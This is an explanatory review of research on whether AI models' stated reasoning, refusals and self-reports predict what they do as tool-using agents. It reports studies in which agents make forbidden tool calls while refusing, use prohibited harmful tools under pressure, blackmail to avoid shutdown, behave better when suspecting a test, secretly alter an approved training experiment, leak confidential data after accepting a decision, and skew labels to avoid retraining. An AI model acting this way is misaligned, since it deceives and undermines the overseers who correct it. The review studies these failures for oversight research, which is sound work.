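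Reasoning is harder to leave out when the model needs it to act. Dhoot and colleagues also gave models hints that they had to decode, for example by doing some arithmetic. For most models, the rate of following these hints without mentioning them fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them but almost always said so. A model that can't do the calculation internally has to write it down, where a monitor can read it. But some models may have failed to decode the hint or ignored it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

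Models also differ in how much they need to write down. On hints that involved multiplying large numbers, writing out the reasoning greatly improved most models' accuracy, but improved Opus 4.8's by at most 12 percentage points. Nobody had asked the models to hide anything, and they tended to write out their reasoning even when they could have managed without it. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop doing this if developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

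## Do refusals and good intentions hold when the model can act?

Refusals are easier to interpret than long reasoning, so many safety tests describe a situation and check whether the model gives an acceptable answer. One widely cited test puts the model in the role of a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers aren't representative of how an agent would act, even one that runs on the same model.

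### Four differences between answering and acting

Questionnaires of this kind rest on the assumption that a model's answers about described situations carry over to its behaviour once software gives it tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption scaffold-generalisation, and they doubt it because answering and acting differ in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing.

A questionnaire usually points out the moral problem, but a model acting as an agent has to notice it for itself. Models also often change their answers when only the wording of a question changes. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at least one prediction is wrong.

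Questionnaire answers and agent actions differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds its actions from small steps that may each look harmless. A model might reject the option "send the customer list to a competitor" and still run a search, an export and an upload that together do the same thing.

An agent also receives feedback and adapts to it, whereas most questionnaires end after one reply. Models make more mistakes once their earlier replies contain mistakes, and people who try to talk them out of their safety training succeed more often in long conversations. In such cases, people may not be able to tell which step was harmful until afterwards.

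Finally, the harness affects how the model works through a task by prompting it to plan, storing its notes and giving it room to reason. On one number puzzle, a simple harness of this kind raised a model's success rate from about 7 to 74 percent. Extra reasoning can also make a model safer. Models trained to recall written safety rules before answering are better at resisting harmful requests.

Most of this shows that agents differ from chatbots, which is weaker than showing that a chatbot's answers are misleading. The puzzle result, for example, is about ability. Questionnaires for people also leave out most of the situations they will face, yet people's answers about a specific act still moderately predict whether they do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their arguments and evidence are preliminary, and that whether answers generalise to agents is an open empirical question.

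Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests as agents, even when nobody tries to trick them. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. If models' answers are biased in their own favour, as their forecasts about themselves are, the errors will mostly make the models look better behaved than they are.

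Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would still accept a questionnaire that had been shown to work. To test one, researchers could train a model to have a known dangerous tendency, then check whether the questionnaire detects it and whether the tendency appears under several different harnesses. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of a model that only chats.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

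Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for refusals and forbidden tool calls in the same run. (Mahajan and colleagues' similarly titled study of values is unrelated.) They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The tools returned invented records containing private data. Most requests were for data the agent was not supposed to access, some made openly and others under a pretext. The rest were legitimate and served as a control.

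The researchers also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version was neutral, another told the agent to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal, and a third encouraged it to use its tools freely. They obtained 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of which involved improper requests.

Under the safety-minded instructions, agents both refused in words and made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with improper requests, or about 5 percent. The table shows the results under these instructions. Where a row adds up to less than 100, the agent made a forbidden call in the remaining runs but neither refused nor disclosed private data.

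| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call and a refusal | Forbidden call and private data in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 7% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 6% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 4% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 7% | 32% |

Every model except Claude handed over the data much more often than it refused and called the tool anyway. A low rate of contradiction can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it rarely refuses.

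Someone reading a refusal needs to know what share of refusals came with a forbidden call. Under the safety-minded instructions, this share ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude to 31.3 percent for DeepSeek. When the instructions encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals). How far a refusal can be trusted therefore depends on the model and on its instructions, which the reader may never see.

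Cartagena and Teixeira scored the agent's final message, which came after all its tool calls, so these figures can't show whether a refusal predicts what an agent does next. An agent may have opened the records, recognised them as private and declined to pass them on. The researchers consider this less likely because 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, with no sign of exploring. But we would also expect a single call followed by a refusal if the agent read the records and then decided not to share them. The call was still a violation, since the agent was not supposed to open the records. The study is good evidence that an agent's words and actions can contradict each other within a run.

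Some of the refusals may not have been the agents' own decisions. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a message explaining the denial, which an agent could have passed on to the user. The paper's rates imply roughly 1,000 contradictions across all three sets of instructions, and only 511 came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking. Contradictions were about twice as common in runs with blocking. The software also removed private data from tool results, so a run that would otherwise have counted as a leak could count as a refusal.

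In one of the recorded runs, Claude did state its intentions before acting. In its reasoning, it identified the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to respect the access controls. It then decided to use the tools anyway and let those controls determine what the user was allowed to see. It tried to read four sets of live credentials, but the software blocked it. A reader would have predicted the attempt only by reading past the resolution to the end of the reasoning.

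Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, report the same pattern across several advanced models. Their agents refused in line with the policy while still proposing unsafe tool actions, and some kept proposing them after a refusal even when software blocked them. These later proposals come closer to showing that a refusal failed to predict what the model did next. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise found no detectable drop in attempted calls when blocking was on, although their test could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. A record with no unsafe executed actions may therefore show only that the software blocked them.

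### Training words and training deeds separately

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly taught models what to write, and that models may choose tools partly through different internal processes. They did not examine the models' internal workings, so this is a hypothesis.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a model's words and deeds can differ. It pairs each question about words, such as an opinion, with a question about a corresponding deed, and covers opinions, ethical values, other values and the application of theories. Cartagena and Teixeira report that the paper found inconsistent answers more than 30 percent of the time, and that training a model only on words or only on deeds had little effect on the other.

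The training result is more useful than the inconsistency rate, which depends on how the researchers matched the questions. If teaching a model to give better answers about values barely changes its choices, a developer can't assume that a better questionnaire score means a better agent. Likewise, a developer who corrects a model's actions may leave its self-description out of date. However, the "deeds" in this test were also written answers to questions. The gap between words and tool calls could be larger, or training on real tool calls might carry over better than training on hypothetical ones.

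### Rules under pressure

In the experiments described so far, the agent had little to lose by refusing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent more to lose. Each of its 979 scenarios gave an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions named the harmful tool, prohibited its use and described the damage it would cause. The scenarios involved computer security, biology, chemistry and agents that copy themselves or acquire resources. The tools were simulated.

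The safe tool always failed, and the agent received an error message indicating a fault in the underlying system, not in its request. If the agent still didn't use the harmful tool, the researchers sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Depending on the version, the messages concerned deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power or a lack of oversight.

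Across 12 models, agents used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of all pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

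Some of the increase may come from repetition. The first column covers one round, while the second covers up to 13 and counts any scenario in which the agent uses the harmful tool at least once. An agent with a constant 4.7 percent chance of using it in each round would use it at least once in 13 rounds in about 46.5 percent of scenarios, almost exactly GPT-4o's result. The same calculation gives about 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half of what Sehwag and colleagues measured, so pressure is a more likely explanation there. Sending some agents 12 neutral reminders instead of pressure would separate the effects of repetition and pressure.

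Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, and more than 99 percent of the answers were no. The researchers present this as a gap between what models profess and what they do. The answers show that the models knew the rule, but not whether they intended to follow it. The answers were also nearly the same throughout, so they could not have been used to predict in which scenarios the models would break the rule.

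The tool's name affected how often the models used it, even when they had been warned about it. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept the explicit warning, average use rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Seeing an agent avoid a tool called "force privilege escalation" is therefore limited evidence that it would avoid the same tool under a harmless-sounding name.

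Because the safe tool always failed, an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule. The experiment therefore measured whether agents would give up, which limits how far these rates apply to ordinary work. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) studies the same kind of conflict and also finds that agents sacrifice safety when they can't complete a task within the rules. It reports that better reasoning speeds up this decline because models construct justifications for the violation. More capable models may thus argue better for breaking a rule without being more likely to keep it. In Sehwag and colleagues' data, general capability was almost unrelated to use of the harmful tool.

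Pressure can also change an agent's actions while its messages stay mild. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which every role ran on Llama 3.3 70B. A founder pressured a manager, who wrote reviews of two traders and divided a fixed 2.0 units of capital between them. The traders' shares differed by an average of 0.55 units when the founder attached no consequences to performance and 0.85 when the founder did. Only 0.3 percent of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away.

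Zhang and colleagues call this understatement rather than deception. The tone and the change in capital both had a clear direction in a fifth of the reviews, and in those reviews the two tended to agree. The evidence that pressure had an effect is fairly weak, since the gap was largest at the second-highest level of pressure and the difference is uncertain without that level. The list of threatening phrases also missed at least three threats of dismissal. But a trader who read only the reviews could easily have underestimated how much was at stake.

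### When the model suspects a test

In 2025, Anthropic tested models for what it calls agentic misalignment by placing them in simulated companies with harmless instructions and an opportunity to do harm. In the best-known scenario, the agent could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that agents from all the leading developers did so, in up to 96 percent of runs.

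The model's statements about whether its situation was real helped predict what it did. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the belief caused the difference, good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. But the runs were not randomly assigned to the two beliefs, and a model already inclined towards blackmail might be more likely to write that the threat was real in order to justify acting.

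In a later, more direct experiment, researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents awareness of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). This is better evidence that suspicion of a test had been reducing blackmail, although interfering with a model's internal activity may have other effects. The rate still stayed low, so suspicion can't be the only reason this model behaved better than those of 2025.

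Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and Lynch and colleagues searched for other failures in newer models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model. Another AI system played the people in the scenarios, and GPT-5.5 judged the results.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has objected to an approved training experiment | Secretly altering the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs; Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten other models, 0 of 200 |
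| A founder hides a payment from investors | Changing company records to conceal it | From 0 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| A company appears to misreport a safety result | Sending confidential information outside | 9 of 260 runs across 13 models |

The researchers developed these scenarios by trying them on particular models until something went wrong. The results show that newer agents can still do these things but are a poor basis for ranking models or estimating how often agents do them in ordinary use.

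Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment scenario. It secretly altered the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test didn't prevent the sabotage here, unlike the pattern with blackmail. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely, and a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

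In the founder scenario, some refusals didn't last. In one run, GPT-5.4 refused a request, then accepted the founder's claim that the matter was settled and drafted a backdated approval for the payment. GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices and altered a file in one run, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it refused to send the notices, and in a third it helped at first but later warned the investors, against the founder's wishes. A refusal in one run was therefore a weak predictor of what GPT-5.5 would do in the next.

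A model may also change what it reports because of how someone will use the report. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of attempts. When told that developers would instead use transcripts with the opposite label for this purpose, it gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent.

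A stricter definition of compliance reduced the wrong labels to 6.7 percent, mostly because Mythos Preview then stopped giving a usable label. Models from other developers changed their labels much less, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend. The experiment didn't ask any model about its own intentions, but it is a reason to be cautious about self-reports that developers plan to use in training, since a model could have a preference about the result there too.

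### Accepting a restriction and then breaking it

The whistleblowing scenario in the same report comes closest to directly testing whether a model keeps to a restriction it has accepted. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found evidence that a forthcoming safety claim was misleading. It reported this to the company's leaders, who reviewed the evidence and told it to drop the issue. The model replied that they had made an informed decision and that it respected their decision.

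The company then released its model, the colleague responsible for the result resigned, and the files disappeared. The agent tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the message. The agent then gave a hesitant employee the evidence, described the ways she could send it outside the company, and helped her word a public question to look routine.

The agent's earlier acceptance may have been sincere, since new events had given it a reason to reconsider, as they might for a person. The harness also replaced its memory with a short summary between simulated days, and a promise can stop influencing the agent if it is no longer in the context. In another run of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to give the same employee its observations because that would revive something it had "committed to drop". Yet Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside in three of its 20 scored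 runs, more than any other model, so whether it kept a commitment in one run was a poor guide to its behaviour overall.

In real deployments, it is often less clear whether an agent stated an intention before it acted. Summer Yue's email agent acknowledged her rule only after it had deleted messages. Another OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, but it isn't known to have agreed to any restriction beforehand. The clearest case is still Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, which announced an end to discount codes and soon went back to offering them.

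That case shows that an agent can accept a limit and then break it in a working business, without a scenario designed to make it do so. It can't show how often this happens, because people are more likely to report an agent that breaks a limit than one that follows it.

The cause is also unclear. Lynch and colleagues note that the shop became profitable in a second phase, after the team upgraded the model and added tools for tracking stock and customers. The upgrade might have made the agent less eager to please, and the tools might have helped it remember what it had decided. Because both changed together, their effects can't be separated. The profit doesn't show that the agent kept its word, either.
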